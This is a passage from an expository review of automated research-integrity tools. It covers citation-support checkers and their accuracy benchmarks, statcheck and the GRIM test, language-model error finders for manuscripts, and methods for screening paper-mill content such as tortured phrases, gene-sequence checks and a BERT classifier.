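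Claims that go further than their source are the hardest to classify. Haan illustrates SemanticCite's categories with three invented examples. The claim that exercise "guarantees" a 50% lower risk of heart disease is "partially supported" when the source reports a reduction of up to 50% in some studies. The claim that coffee cures cancer is "unsupported" when the source reports inconclusive evidence of a lower risk. The claim that vitamin D prevents "all cases" of osteoporosis is "uncertain" when the source describes varying effectiveness. All three claims turn a cautious finding into a certain one, yet each gets a different verdict. If the definitions allow this, two careful readers or two models could easily disagree about which verdict applies.

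Li and colleagues divide overstatement into two categories. One covers findings applied to the wrong population or setting, such as a result from adults cited as if it held for children. The other covers exaggerated strength of evidence, such as a correlation reported as a cause. Another category covers retracted or outdated sources, which would pass a check that only compares the statement with the source's text. Authors can see from these labels what to fix, whereas with "partially supported" they mostly have to reread the source.

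### Several references on one sentence

Suppose a manuscript cites two trials for the statement that a drug lowers blood pressure and is safe in pregnancy. One trial measured blood pressure and the other studied pregnant women. Together they support the statement, but neither does alone. SemanticCite assesses each source separately and would label both "partially supported". Haan acknowledges this limitation.

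*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024), a study of text written by language models, asked human annotators to judge whether a sentence's sources together supported everything in it, then to mark each source that supported at least some of it. A sentence can therefore be fully supported even if one of its references supports none of it. A program could likewise pool the passages from all the sources before judging the sentence.

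RefVerifier instead splits the sentence and assigns each reference its own claim. This works for the drug example if the author has placed each reference next to the right clause. It works less well when all the references come at the end of the sentence, as they often do. Reviewers also reported that the tool checked lists item by item when it should have considered the items together.

### From SciFact to whole manuscripts

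The SciFact dataset (2020) established a standard test for checking scientific claims. It contains about 1,400 expert-written claims, each paired with abstracts that support or refute it. Later datasets are closer to real citations. Citation-Integrity (2024) uses actual citing sentences and full biomedical papers. SCitance (2024) also starts from citing sentences, but a language model wrote the false versions. SciCiteVal (2026) contains deliberately distorted citations from several fields.

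Mocan and colleagues ran RefVerifier on samples from all four datasets, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. They supplied the correct passages, so the figures measure only the final judgement. None of the datasets has a category for partial support, so the table shows accuracy both with verdicts of partial support counted as "supported" and with them counted as "not enough information".

| Dataset | Partial support counts as "supported" | Partial support counts as "not enough information" |
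|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 91% | 65% |
| SCitance | 78% | 60% |
| Citation-Integrity | 72% | 32% |
| SciCiteVal | 66% | 39% |

The SciFact result is weak evidence of how the tool would perform on real manuscripts, because SciFact's claims are short and clear and its evidence comes from abstracts. Citation-Integrity is the most relevant of the four datasets. The gap of 40 percentage points there means the tool answered "partially supported" for at least 40% of the citations. This is partly because the dataset puts oversimplified claims in the same class as contradicted ones. But a verdict given to so many citations does little to help a reviewer decide which to examine.

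Accuracy fell further when RefVerifier used its own search to find passages. On 100 citations from Citation-Integrity, GPT-5.6-Terra was right 72% to 73% of the time with the correct passages and 59% to 64% with the search's three top-ranked passages. Smaller models scored 52% to 58% with the top-ranked passages.

In the test on eight complete manuscripts, verdicts from the version that reads full papers matched those of a human annotator 71% of the time. This figure should be treated with caution because only one person judged the claims. Most of the citations were also sound, so a program that accepted every citation could have scored well.

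RefVerifier rated 25 of 118 claims "partially supported" where the annotator had chosen "supported". If a partial verdict counts as a flag, the tool flags at least a fifth of sound citations. The median manuscript that Mocan and colleagues processed had about 60 claims. At the error rate found in medicine, about 10 of these would be wrong. The tool would also flag about 10 of the 50 sound ones, so even if it caught every error, only about half of its flags would be correct.

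That precision is still far higher than the 5% or so estimated earlier for a good existence checker, because misreported sources are much more common than fabricated ones. But a false flag takes longer to resolve, since somebody has to read the passage and perhaps the rest of the paper. RefVerifier helps by opening the cited paper at the relevant lines. It took a median of 11 minutes per manuscript, mostly to find and download sources.

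Eleven experienced reviewers tried the tool and rated it very useful, but most said they would recheck a "not supported" verdict before relying on it. Thirty-five users gave RefLens an average of 4.15 out of 5 for information quality and trust. Lee and colleagues have not yet published accuracy figures, and users who saw a demonstration could not have known how many errors the system missed.

### Tests with machine-made labels or errors

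Human labels are expensive, so some developers have used language models to label citations instead. Haan had GPT-4.1 label 1,111 citations from eight fields, trained small models on most of these citations, and tested them on 112. The two larger models gave the same verdict as GPT-4.1 in 66% of cases. This score measures how well a small model imitates GPT-4.1, so a model that reads a source correctly is marked wrong if GPT-4.1 misread it.

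Haan also reports a weighted accuracy of 84%, which gives partial credit for near misses. But the scale ranks "uncertain" below "unsupported", so a model loses more credit for labeling a sound citation "uncertain" than for labeling it "unsupported", although an author would much prefer "uncertain".

Li and colleagues created a larger test from one highly cited recent paper in each of 254 subject categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 25 sentences that cited each paper falsely, and another model and several experts checked them. After revisions, the test had 6,350 items. BibAgent succeeded on an item if it recognised the false citation and explained the error correctly in at least one of three attempts.

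With access to the sources, BibAgent scored 100% when it used Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 3 Pro. The same models scored 94% and 97% when they received the whole paper in one prompt. BibAgent's main advantage here was that it processed 45% to 79% less text, depending on the model. For paywalled sources, Li and colleagues used only the 3,810 easier items. The best score was 80%, with GPT-5, compared with 36% when GPT-5 searched the web instead.

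These scores are much higher than RefVerifier's, but they do not show that BibAgent is a better checker. Every test item was a false citation, so the test could not measure how often BibAgent flags sound ones. Each item comes with a corrected sentence, and running BibAgent on those would measure this. Allowing three attempts per item also raises the scores. If all items were equally hard and the attempts independent, a 42% success rate per attempt would be enough for a score of 80%. Finally, errors deliberately generated with a language model may be clearer than those made by an author who has misunderstood a paper.

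Two other projects aim to make large-scale checking affordable. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to judge whether a biomedical article supports a statement, because they considered frontier models such as GPT-5 too expensive. In *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a language model's reasoning to train a cheaper model that also uses the network of citations around a paper. They report the best results so far on three benchmarks. A citation's unusual position in the network may help an editor choose what to check, but the editor would still need a passage from the source to show an author what is wrong.

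### Wrong identifiers are a different problem

AI-written text also needs to be checked against its cited sources. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that in SourceCheckup, an automated evaluation of medical answers from language models, answers with working links were not always fully supported, even when the models could search for sources.

Reports on a newer study do not clearly distinguish unsupported statements from wrong identifiers. Shin and colleagues had three models with web search write 270 reviews on cardiology topics and checked all 8,050 references. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) reports that 11.5% of references were problematic for GPT-5.5, 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only 0.6% of the errors were pure fabrications, while 77% were "misattributions".

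Yesil Science defines a misattribution as a valid PubMed number that leads to a different article, although it presents these cases as real papers cited for claims they never made. Under that definition, the author, title and claim could all be correct and only the number wrong, which an existence check can detect without reading the paper. This may also explain why an automated checker in the study caught 60 of 62 problematic references and wrongly flagged only about 3 of 208 sound ones. That is far better than any system discussed here has done at judging whether real citations support their claims.

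### How far people agree

Accuracy figures depend on human verdicts, and people do not always agree on whether a source supports a statement. Seven of the studies that Baethge and Jergas combined reported agreement between raters, with an average kappa of 0.73 and a range from 0.61 to 0.96. The experts who classified 500 of BibAgent's false citations also reached 0.73, but that figure measures agreement on the type of error and excludes cases in which any expert chose "other" or "uncertain".

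If two raters each judge 17% of quotations to be wrong, they would give the same verdict on 72% of quotations by chance alone (0.83² + 0.17²). A kappa of 0.73 means that their agreement is 73% of the way from that level to perfect agreement, so they agree on about 92% of quotations. Agreement is lower on the suspected errors, where each rater would confirm only about 78% of those the other had found.

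A program as good as a trained human rater would therefore have a recall and precision of about 78% when measured against another rater. Scores far above this on real citations would suggest that the test contains mostly clear cases or that the program has learned one rater's habits. Raters may also agree more on major errors than on minor ones, so a journal would get more dependable flags if its checker looked only for claims that the source contradicts or never mentions.

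## Checking a paper's claims against its own evidence

An internal check looks for contradictions within a single paper, so it avoids the main obstacle to a support check, which is getting the full text of other papers. The simplest programs apply one arithmetic rule to one kind of number. Language models can look for almost any kind of error, but someone then has to check whether each reported error is real.

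### Recomputing p-values

Psychology papers usually report a statistical test in a form such as "t(28) = 1.90, p = .03". The *test statistic*, 1.90, measures an effect relative to the random variation in the data. The *degrees of freedom*, 28, dep
end on the number of participants. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below .05. A program can recompute the p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom.

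statcheck, a free program by Nuijten and Epskamp, does this automatically. *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) explains that it searches a paper's text for results in this format, recognises five common test statistics and compares the recomputed p-value with the printed one. In the example, the recomputed value is .068, so statcheck would flag the result. According to *Distinguishing articles in questionable and non-questionable journals using quantitative indicators* (2024), the program allows for rounding and separates ordinary inconsistencies from those that change whether a finding is significant. This one does, because .03 is below the usual limit and .068 is above it.

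The authors may still be right if they tested for an effect in only one direction, because the p-value then halves to .034, which rounds to .03. statcheck therefore looks for words that suggest a one-sided test. It cannot detect p-values that authors have adjusted because they ran several tests. For example, t(28) = 2.20 gives p = .036, but an author who made three comparisons might multiply this by three and correctly report .11, which statcheck would flag as an error.

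The program's creators concede this limitation but maintain that the tool is valid. Schmidt disagreed in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016), and in a 2017 postscript calculated error rates from the creators' data. Among 1,120 tests, statcheck correctly flagged 29 inconsistent results, wrongly flagged 19 sound ones and missed an estimated 27, giving it a precision of 60% and a recall of 52%. *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (2024) rejects the tool altogether.

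Much of the low recall probably comes from statcheck failing to read tests in the text, not from its arithmetic. It failed to recognise 435 of the 1,120 tests. About 5% of all the tests were inconsistent, so we would expect about 22 inconsistent tests among those 435, which would account for most of the 27 misses. Pleunes (2025), in *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*, explored using AI to extract the numbers and leaving the calculation to the fixed rule. A precision of 60% is good for a check that a person can confirm in a minute, but a paper without flags may use a format that statcheck cannot read.

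### Means that cannot occur

The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) needs only a mean and a sample size. Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, designed it for whole-number data, such as answers on a scale from 1 to 7. These answers add up to a whole number, so the mean of *n* answers must equal a whole number divided by *n*.

Suppose a paper reports that 23 people gave whole-number ratings with a mean of 3.47. Multiplying 3.47 by 23 gives 79.81, but the ratings must add up to a whole number. The nearest totals, 79 and 80, give means of 3.43 and 3.48, so no set of 23 whole-number ratings has a mean that rounds to 3.47.

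The GRIM test becomes weaker as the sample grows. With 23 people, a mean can have only 23 of the 100 possible two-digit decimal endings, so GRIM would catch about 77% of wrong means if their decimals were random. With 80 people it would catch only 20%, and with 100 or more it catches none, because every two-decimal mean is then possible.

An impossible mean can have an innocent explanation. In the example, 80/23 is 3.478, which becomes 3.47 if the authors cut off the extra digits instead of rounding. If four people skipped the question, a total of 66 from the other 19 also gives 3.47. If each rating is itself the average of four questions, there are 92 answers, and a total of 319 gives 3.47. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) discusses such borderline failures and the misuse of the test on PubPeer, a website where readers comment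 on published papers. A checker should therefore confirm the type of data and the number of answers before it reports an error.

Brown and Heathers tried the test on 260 psychology articles. Only 71 contained suitable data, and 36 of those had at least one apparently impossible mean. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine datasets, all of which confirmed at least one reporting error. This is good evidence that GRIM finds real errors, but authors who shared their data may differ from those who did not.

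### Asking a language model to find errors

A language model can look for errors without a separate rule for each kind. The program gives it the whole paper and asks for a list of errors with their locations, and a second model or a person then removes the false flags. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an early experiment in which models found the planted error in 7 of 13 computer-science papers.

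Real errors proved much harder to detect. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents SPOT, a benchmark of 91 errors from 83 papers in ten fields. The team drew candidate errors from authors' explanations for withdrawing papers from arXiv and from PubPeer comments, and kept only those that the original authors had acknowledged and that a reader could identify from the paper alone. Of these, 59 had led to corrections and 32 to retractions. A model's answer counted as correct only if it named the right location and described the same error.

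OpenAI's o3 did best, with 21.1% recall and 6.1% precision. When Son and colleagues ran it four times and combined the results, it found 37.8% of the errors, so a single run missed many errors that the model could sometimes detect. The models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so these scores are a historical baseline.

SPOT counts every flag outside its list of 91 errors as false, which limits the precision a model can score. The reported rates imply that o3 raised about 315 flags, so its precision would have been only 29% even if it had found all 91 errors. Its real precision could have been higher if many of the other flags were correct, but experts who examined flags in two papers found only one genuine error missing from the list, a wrong unit of area.

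Their review also shows that a false flag can look convincing. In a chemistry paper, o3 reported a contradiction between an optimal acid concentration of 0.006–0.016 M and the 0.2 M the authors used in their experiments. But 0.2 M was the acid's concentration before the authors added it to the mixture, and the smaller figures were for the final mixture. In a mathematics paper, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both flagged only the one section unaffected by the real error.

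### A check of 2,500 AI papers

By late 2025, a newer model and a second round of checking had made the flags much more reliable. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) checked 2,500 papers from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and the journal TMLR. One copy of GPT-5 listed objective errors, such as wrong formulas and calculations. Another copy reviewed the list, removed the errors it judged to be false alarms and marked any that might affect the paper's results. The check cost less than 50 cents per paper.

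Bianchi and colleagues then judged all 316 flags in a sample of 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. To measure recall, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of the errors. The precision sample included only papers with at least one potentially serious flag, and the judges had built the checker, so an outside test might give a lower precision.

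Scoring partly explains why precision was 83% here but 6% on SPOT. Bianchi and colleagues counted any genuine mistake, including a typing error in an equation, while SPOT counted only the errors on its list. A checker that found five small but genuine mistakes in a paper and missed the reason for its retraction would have 100% precision under the first rule and 0% under the second.

The checker reported an average of 4.7 errors per paper and flagged at least one in 99.2% of papers. The average for NeurIPS rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices do not fully explain the rise, because it also appeared when the checker read only the first ten pages. If the measured precision and recall held for all the papers, each would contain about six or seven real mistakes. Most would be minor, though people judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes to be potentially serious.

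Many of the false flags came from converting the PDF to text. In one case, the conversion lost a square root and turned a correct rate of 1/√n into 1/n, which the model then reported as wrong. In another, it lost the indentation that showed which condition an "else" belonged to. Extraction errors cause similar false alarms in reference checkers, and a person can usually dismiss them by looking at the original page.

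### Newer models

Several 2026 tests show a large improvement. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports the steepest gains, on papers that estimate the effects of government policies. Its benchmark measures whether a checker finds errors that fall into a published list of categories. Recall was about 30% with the first reasoning models, eighteen months earlier. The best models reached about 83% by February 2026, and Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99% in July.

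That figure applies to papers with a single error. Recall falls when a paper contains several, possibly because a model that has found one convincing problem searches less thoroughly for others. The models' stated confidence is also too unreliable to use in deciding which papers a person can safely skip.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 for about 30 cents per paper. All the systems combined caught 93, because different models often missed different errors. But GPT-5.5 alone made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and Litvak did not check how many were correct. Pooling several systems would give a reviewer many more comments to examine.

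Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, also measured false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints, and ran twelve systems on both the altered papers and clean copies. Their own system, Skepthical, had the highest recall in astrophysics (71%), and GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions had the highest in machine learning (81%). Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%, and mathematical flags were the main source of false alarms. However, a panel of language models decided most cases, and Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the mathematical flags, which could favour Skepthical.

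The choice of model mattered most. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's recall to 37% but barely changed GPT-5.5's.

| Test | Errors | Best recall | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 91 real errors that authors acknowledged | 21% | o3 |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 planted in five AI papers | 60% | GPT-5, two passes |
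| Litvak | 100 planted in ten psychology papers | 71% | GPT-5.5 |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 357 planted in 30 preprints | 71% (astrophysics), 81% (machine learning) | Skepthical, GPT-5.5 |
| Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott | Errors from a fixed list, one per paper | 99% | Codex 5.6 Sol |

The rows do not form a single trend, because planted errors may be easier to find than those that slipped past an author and two or three reviewers. Litvak's first planted errors were so easy that the models found them immediately. The rise from 30% to 99% is more informative because all the models took the same test. Results in medicine are similar. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026) reports that language models outperformed people at finding methodological errors in clinical studies, and that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99%.

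Mathematics offers the best recent evidence on natural errors, because a model can often prove a theorem false by giving a counterexample. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-6.1 Sol searched for counterexamples to the main theorems of 656 arXiv papers posted between January 2025 and July 2026. It reported a major error, one that required reworking a central claim, in about 6% of the papers and an easily repaired error in another 30%.

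The rate of major errors fell to 1.5% (two of 137) among papers from August and September 2026. At the earlier rate we would expect about eight such papers, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Some authors had probably run an AI check and fixed the errors before posting. The newer papers may also contain more AI-written arguments, and mistakes in those may be harder for a model to detect.

Mathematicians can also check whether a flagged mistake is real. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen published papers, and all five mistakes it flagged were real. One was in a proof he published in 2023 and had long doubted.

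### Scanning the published literature

The first large-scale attempts to run such checks followed a scare in late 2024, when news outlets warned that black plastic kitchen utensils contained worrying levels of flame retardants. Nature's *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025) reports that the underlying study contained an arithmetic error, which made the level of one chemical appear to exceed the safe limit when it was only a tenth of that limit. Researchers then showed that a language model could find the error in seconds.

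This led to The Black Spatula Project, an open group of volunteers that set out to measure how many errors language models can find in papers and how serious those errors are. It had analysed about 500 papers by early 2025. heise's *No more calculation errors?* explains that the volunteers tried different prompts on general models such as o1 and Claude 3.5, at a cost of 15 cents to several dollars per paper. YesNoError, a company linked to a cryptocurrency, started around the same time as the project. It ran several specialised agents on each paper and had a language model combine their results.

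The Black Spatula Project said that about 10% of the errors it reported were false. ArnoldIT's *AI Checks Professors Work* (2025) quotes Nature's report that YesNoError had counted its false positives for only about 100 mathematical errors. Neither figure is strong evidence of how well the tools perform across the literature, where methods and conventions vary widely. Academica's *How AI tools are being used to identify errors in research papers* notes that some researchers worried about damage to reputations. This concern is reasonable, because a public accusation can harm an author before any expert has examined it.

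A 2026 audit of astrophysics had this problem even with a much stronger model. A widely shared post announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published papers. The post mentioned 50,000 audited papers, but *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that most of them received only a shallow screen for signs such as plagiarism or chatbot text. The 872 errors came from a detailed check of 659 papers.

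Durrett asked an astrophysicist, Paul Torrey, to examine some of the flags. The first was on a study's claim that its simulations agreed with observations of how the chemical content of galaxies changes over time. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and did not consider it an error. The checker's proposed correction relied heavily on a calibration method that astronomers generally avoid. Torrey had no obvious reason to protect the study, since he had co-written a paper criticising its claim. Durrett concludes that many of the supposed errors were the AI's own, and that human experts had to spend time correcting them.

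### What a program can settle from the text

An error is easiest to confirm when the paper contains both of the contradictory statements. In one paper that Bianchi and colleagues checked, the text reported 500 optimisation steps, while the table listed 1,000. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested models on planted contradictions, such as a claim that one method "significantly outperforms" another with p = 0.08. A reader can confirm such errors without knowing the field, although only the authors can say which of two conflicting numbers is right.

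A reader can also confirm a mathematical error from the text if the paper gives complete definitions. Another paper in the GPT-5 study claimed that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices is always positive semidefinite. A matrix *M* has this property if *x*ᵀ*Mx* is never negative for any vector *x*. The claim fails when *A* has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) and *B* has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). Both matrices are positive semidefinite because *x*ᵀ*Ax* = *x*₁² and *x*ᵀ*Bx* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂)², but *x*ᵀ*ABx* = *x*₁(*x*₁ + *x*₂), which is −1 when *x* = (1, −2).

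Calculation tools help with numerical claims. In the astrophysics test, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the planted numerical errors when it only read the paper, and 91% when it could also write and run code, with the same instructions. Finding errors in how a paper describes other people's work requires the cited sources.

Other flags depend on knowledge of the field. GPT-5 correctly objected when a paper said that a dataset of about 0.3 million pairs contained 30 million, but nothing in the paper contradicted the larger number, so the model must have remembered the true size from its training data. The acid concentrations and the galaxy simulations show how the same kind of reasoning fails when the model does not know how specialists work. An expert should review such flags before anyone calls the flagged claims errors.

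Missing information is harder still to detect. The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all deletions. In one case, Litvak removed the statements that the authors had registered their plans in advance and reported all their measures. A careful reviewer would ask whether the authors had tried several analyses and reported only the successful ones. Nothing in the remaining text was false, so a search for contradictions could not reveal the omission. A fixed checklist of required statements would probably work better for such cases.

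Some errors are visible only in the code or data. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) describes an audit in which AI agents tried to reproduce the results of papers presented as talks at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The main advantage claimed in one paper was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but 6.31% were trained in the released model. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in only 34 of the 92 papers that had at least five testable claims. But a failed attempt does not prove that a paper is wrong, because some papers had missing files or outdated software, and four relied on models that were no longer available.

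Access to the underlying files matters even more for AI-generated papers. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports that a study found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers and exposed the limits of checking only the final manuscript. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment that, to address this, linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files that produced them. Maier considers AI agents reliable checkers when they can run the code. Without such records, an author can invent a complete set of consistent results that passes an internal check.

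## Screening for paper-mill content

An invented study can be internally consistent and cite only real papers, so it may pass every check described so far. But paper mills produce such studies in bulk, which leaves repeated phrases, materials and contacts that software can look for across many manuscripts.

A paper mill often starts from a template and changes the gene, drug or disease for each new manuscript. The researchers who buy places on the author list may never have worked together. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier investigations reporting that mills earn tens of millions of dollars a year, may send one manuscript to several journals at once, and sometimes bribe editors. After buying the smaller publisher Hindawi, Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected mill papers and closed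 19 journals in two years.

Estimates of how much paper-mill content exists vary widely. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that in an analysis of 53,000 submissions to six publishers, the share of suspect submissions ranged from 2% to 46% depending on the journal. ISMPP (2026), a society of medical publication professionals, reports that the number of suspicious new papers doubles every 1.5 years, while the number of authentic papers doubles every 15 years. These figures count papers that look suspicious, so their accuracy depends on how reliable the signals used to flag them are.

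### Odd synonyms

A *tortured phrase* is an odd synonym that paraphrasing software substitutes for an established term. In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) collected examples such as "profound neural organization" for "deep neural network" and "haze figuring" for "cloud computing". Because the software does not treat "random forest" as the name of a statistical method, it may replace the term with "irregular timberland".

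The three researchers found their first examples by chance and used them to find more. In May 2021, they searched Dimensions, a large index of scholarly papers, for 30 of the phrases. The journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had the most matching papers. Its median time from submission to acceptance had fallen from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021. Many of its papers also shared almost identical dates of submission, revision and acceptance, including one group of 30. Hasty review would explain how such wording was published, since any specialist who read the papers should have noticed it.

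Cabanac and colleagues then built the Problematic Paper Screener, a public website that automates the search. It uses more than 7,000 suspect expressions and, according to Cabanac in *Problematic Paper Screener*, searches 130 million publications every week. Some search patterns look for several words within a five-word window, which catches variants with an extra word in the middle. According to its *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector* page, the site lists a paper only if it contains at least five tortured phrases or one obvious one, such as "sign to clamor" for "signal to noise". Only 3% of papers with any match meet this rule. Volunteers read the listed papers and report real problems on PubPeer. Cabanac credits the screener with a role in more than 1,000 retractions.

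The strict rule is necessary because some matches are false positives. "Enormous information" is a tortured form of "big data", but it can also be ordinary English. Dimensions ignores punctuation, so the end of one sentence and the start of the next can together match a suspect phrase. Papers about tortured phrases also contain them. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) predicts that the screener will flag it and relies on the human check to clear it.

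The same paper states that tortured phrases do not come from writing in a second language. This is convincing because a researcher who has read the English literature on random forests will know the term. But Cabanac and colleagues considered automatic translation a possible source, and an individual author can use a free rewriting website to disguise copied text. A tortured phrase is therefore strong evidence that software altered the text and weaker evidence that a mill sold it.

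In *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues tested the screener's search by writing a program that looks for the same expressions directly in the text of papers, without Dimensions. They ran it on Hindawi articles from 2020 to 2022. The program flagged 2,455 articles and the screener flagged 3,371, but only 1,948 appeared on both lists. Among the first 200 results they examined, both methods had correctly found a listed expression in 100. Another 48 were false matches caused by problems with the database or the queries. The new program had missed the other 52, partly because it skipped figures, tables and references. Finding a listed expression in an article does not establish that the article is fraudulent.

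A fixed list also misses phrases that nobody has reported yet. *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024) used a language model's predictions to find words that do not fit their context, with a recall of 87% and a precision of 61%, so experts still had to check the results. Coverage is thinner outside science and engineering. *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (Clausse, Badalova and colleagues, 2025) searched for mangled versions of terms that have standard abbreviations and found 32 problematic documents. Mills may be less active in those fields, or the screener's list may include fewer of their phrases.

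### Wrong gene sequences and cell lines

Many suspected mill papers describe switching off a gene in cancer cells. These experiments use short strands of DNA or RNA, and the order of the letters in a strand determines which gene it binds to. Authors usually list these sequences in the paper.

Seek & Blastn extracts each sequence, notes its stated target, and searches a database of known genes for the closest match. If a sequence that supposedly targets gene A matches only gene B, the experiment could not have worked as described. The tool also checks control sequences, which should not bind to any human gene. A person then has to confirm the result, because the program can misread a table or link a sequence to the wrong gene name.

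A paper mill that never runs an experiment doesn't have to order the DNA or RNA strands it describes, so it wouldn't discover that a sequence is wrong. If the mill reuses a template, the error can spread from one paper to the next. Honest researchers also make such errors by mistyping a sequence or copying it from an unreliable paper. One wrong letter in an otherwise correct sequence looks like a simple mistake, but several sequences that match unrelated genes are much harder to explain.

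Similar problems affect *cell lines*, populations of cells that laboratories grow and share. Some papers name lines that nobody can trace, and others use mislabelled lines. The Problematic Paper Screener's *Frequently Asked Questions* page lists separate detectors for cell lines and for Seek & Blastn results. Scancar and colleagues mention two misidentified lines, BGC-823 and BEL-7402, that appear almost exclusively in papers from Chinese institutions. Mills may favour these lines because they are common in research on popular topics, but a laboratory that received a mislabelled sample would make the same mistake in good faith.

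### Reused images

ISMPP describes banks of images that mills create and market to researchers. One photograph of cells may therefore illustrate different experiments in papers by unrelated authors. Two commercial tools, Imagetwin and Proofig, look for such copies within a manuscript and in published papers. They have to recognise a picture even if somebody has rotated, cropped or stretched it. Proofig also looks for AI-generated images. *Proofig AI Joins the Silverchair Universe* (Hansen, 2026) reports that the tool became available within ScholarOne Manuscripts, a widely used submission system, in November 2026. Independent figures for the accuracy of either product are hard to find.

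A duplicated image is often a real fault, but it does not necessarily come from a paper mill. Richardson and colleagues (2025) cite an analysis of more than 20,000 articles from 1995 to 2014, in which 3.8% contained inappropriately duplicated images. Investigators first reported paper mills only in the 2010s, so mislabelled files and individual misconduct probably account for many of those cases. Two identical panels in one paper may result from a mistake in assembling the figure, but if two unconnected groups publish the same photograph as their own, they probably had a common source.

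### Formulaic studies of open health data

Some mass-produced papers contain no invented data. Governments publish large health surveys for anyone to analyse, and a template can turn them into papers with little effort. In 2025, Suchak and colleagues drew attention in *PLOS Biology* to formulaic papers based on one such survey, the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey. A typical paper relates a single factor, such as a blood measurement, to a single disease, so changing either one produces another paper.

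A program can screen for paper-mill content by looking for repeated study designs in titles, abstracts and methods. Checking the calculations within each paper may find no errors, because the problem is the number of unreported tests. Bishop (2026), in *Paper Mills*, describes an older form of this problem, in which a study tests 100 pollutants and reports only the one that showed an association with health. If none of the 100 had an effect, about five would still pass the usual significance threshold of .05 by chance. A mill could sell each of the five as a separate paper, and a reader of one paper would not know about the other 99 tests.

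Slashdot's *Journals Infiltrated With 'Copycat' Papers That Can Be Written By AI* quotes a *Nature* report on more than 400 copycat papers published in 112 journals over four and a half years. The researchers behind the analysis also showed that AI-generated biomedical studies could evade publishers' plagiarism checks. They warned that mills might be exploiting open health data, which falls short of claiming that mills wrote the 400 papers. Students and honest researchers also use this survey data, often with simple designs, and governments publish it for that purpose. A formulaic design gives an editor good reason to ask which other combinations of variables the authors tried and why they chose this one.

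### A classifier trained on retracted papers

Scancar and colleagues trained a program to recognise the general wording of mill papers without specifying which phrases or faults to look for.

Their examples came from the Retraction Watch database, which records retractions and the reasons for them. They selected the 2,202 cancer papers that had "paper mill" listed as a reason and an abstract still available. For comparison, they chose the same number of presumably genuine papers. A third came from institutions in Sweden, Finland and Norway, which had no recorded mill retractions, and a third from four prestigious journals, including *Cell*. Another 28% were highly cited papers from Taiwan, and the other 5% were papers by Chinese researchers in the same four journals.

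The program uses BERT, an older and fairly small language model that can learn to sort text into categories. It reads only the title and abstract, one sentence at a time. During training, every sentence from a retracted paper counted as mill text, even an ordinary remark about lung cancer. For a new paper, the program estimates the probability that each sentence is mill text and averages these probabilities into a score. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 would give a score of 0.7. The program compares the score with a threshold, which Scancar and colleagues chose to keep false positives low.

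They tested the model on papers it had not seen in training:

| Test | Mill papers flagged | Presumed genuine papers flagged | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraction Watch papers and controls | 239 of 276 | 12 of 275 | 87% | 4.4% |
| Papers suspected by image experts, and new controls | 2,698 of 3,094 | 27 of 3,100 | 87% | 0.9% |

The screening tool flagged 261,245 of 2,647,471 cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024, or 9.87%. The share flagged each year rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s, and peaked in 2022. Even in the top 10% of journals by impact factor, the share exceeded 10% in 2022.

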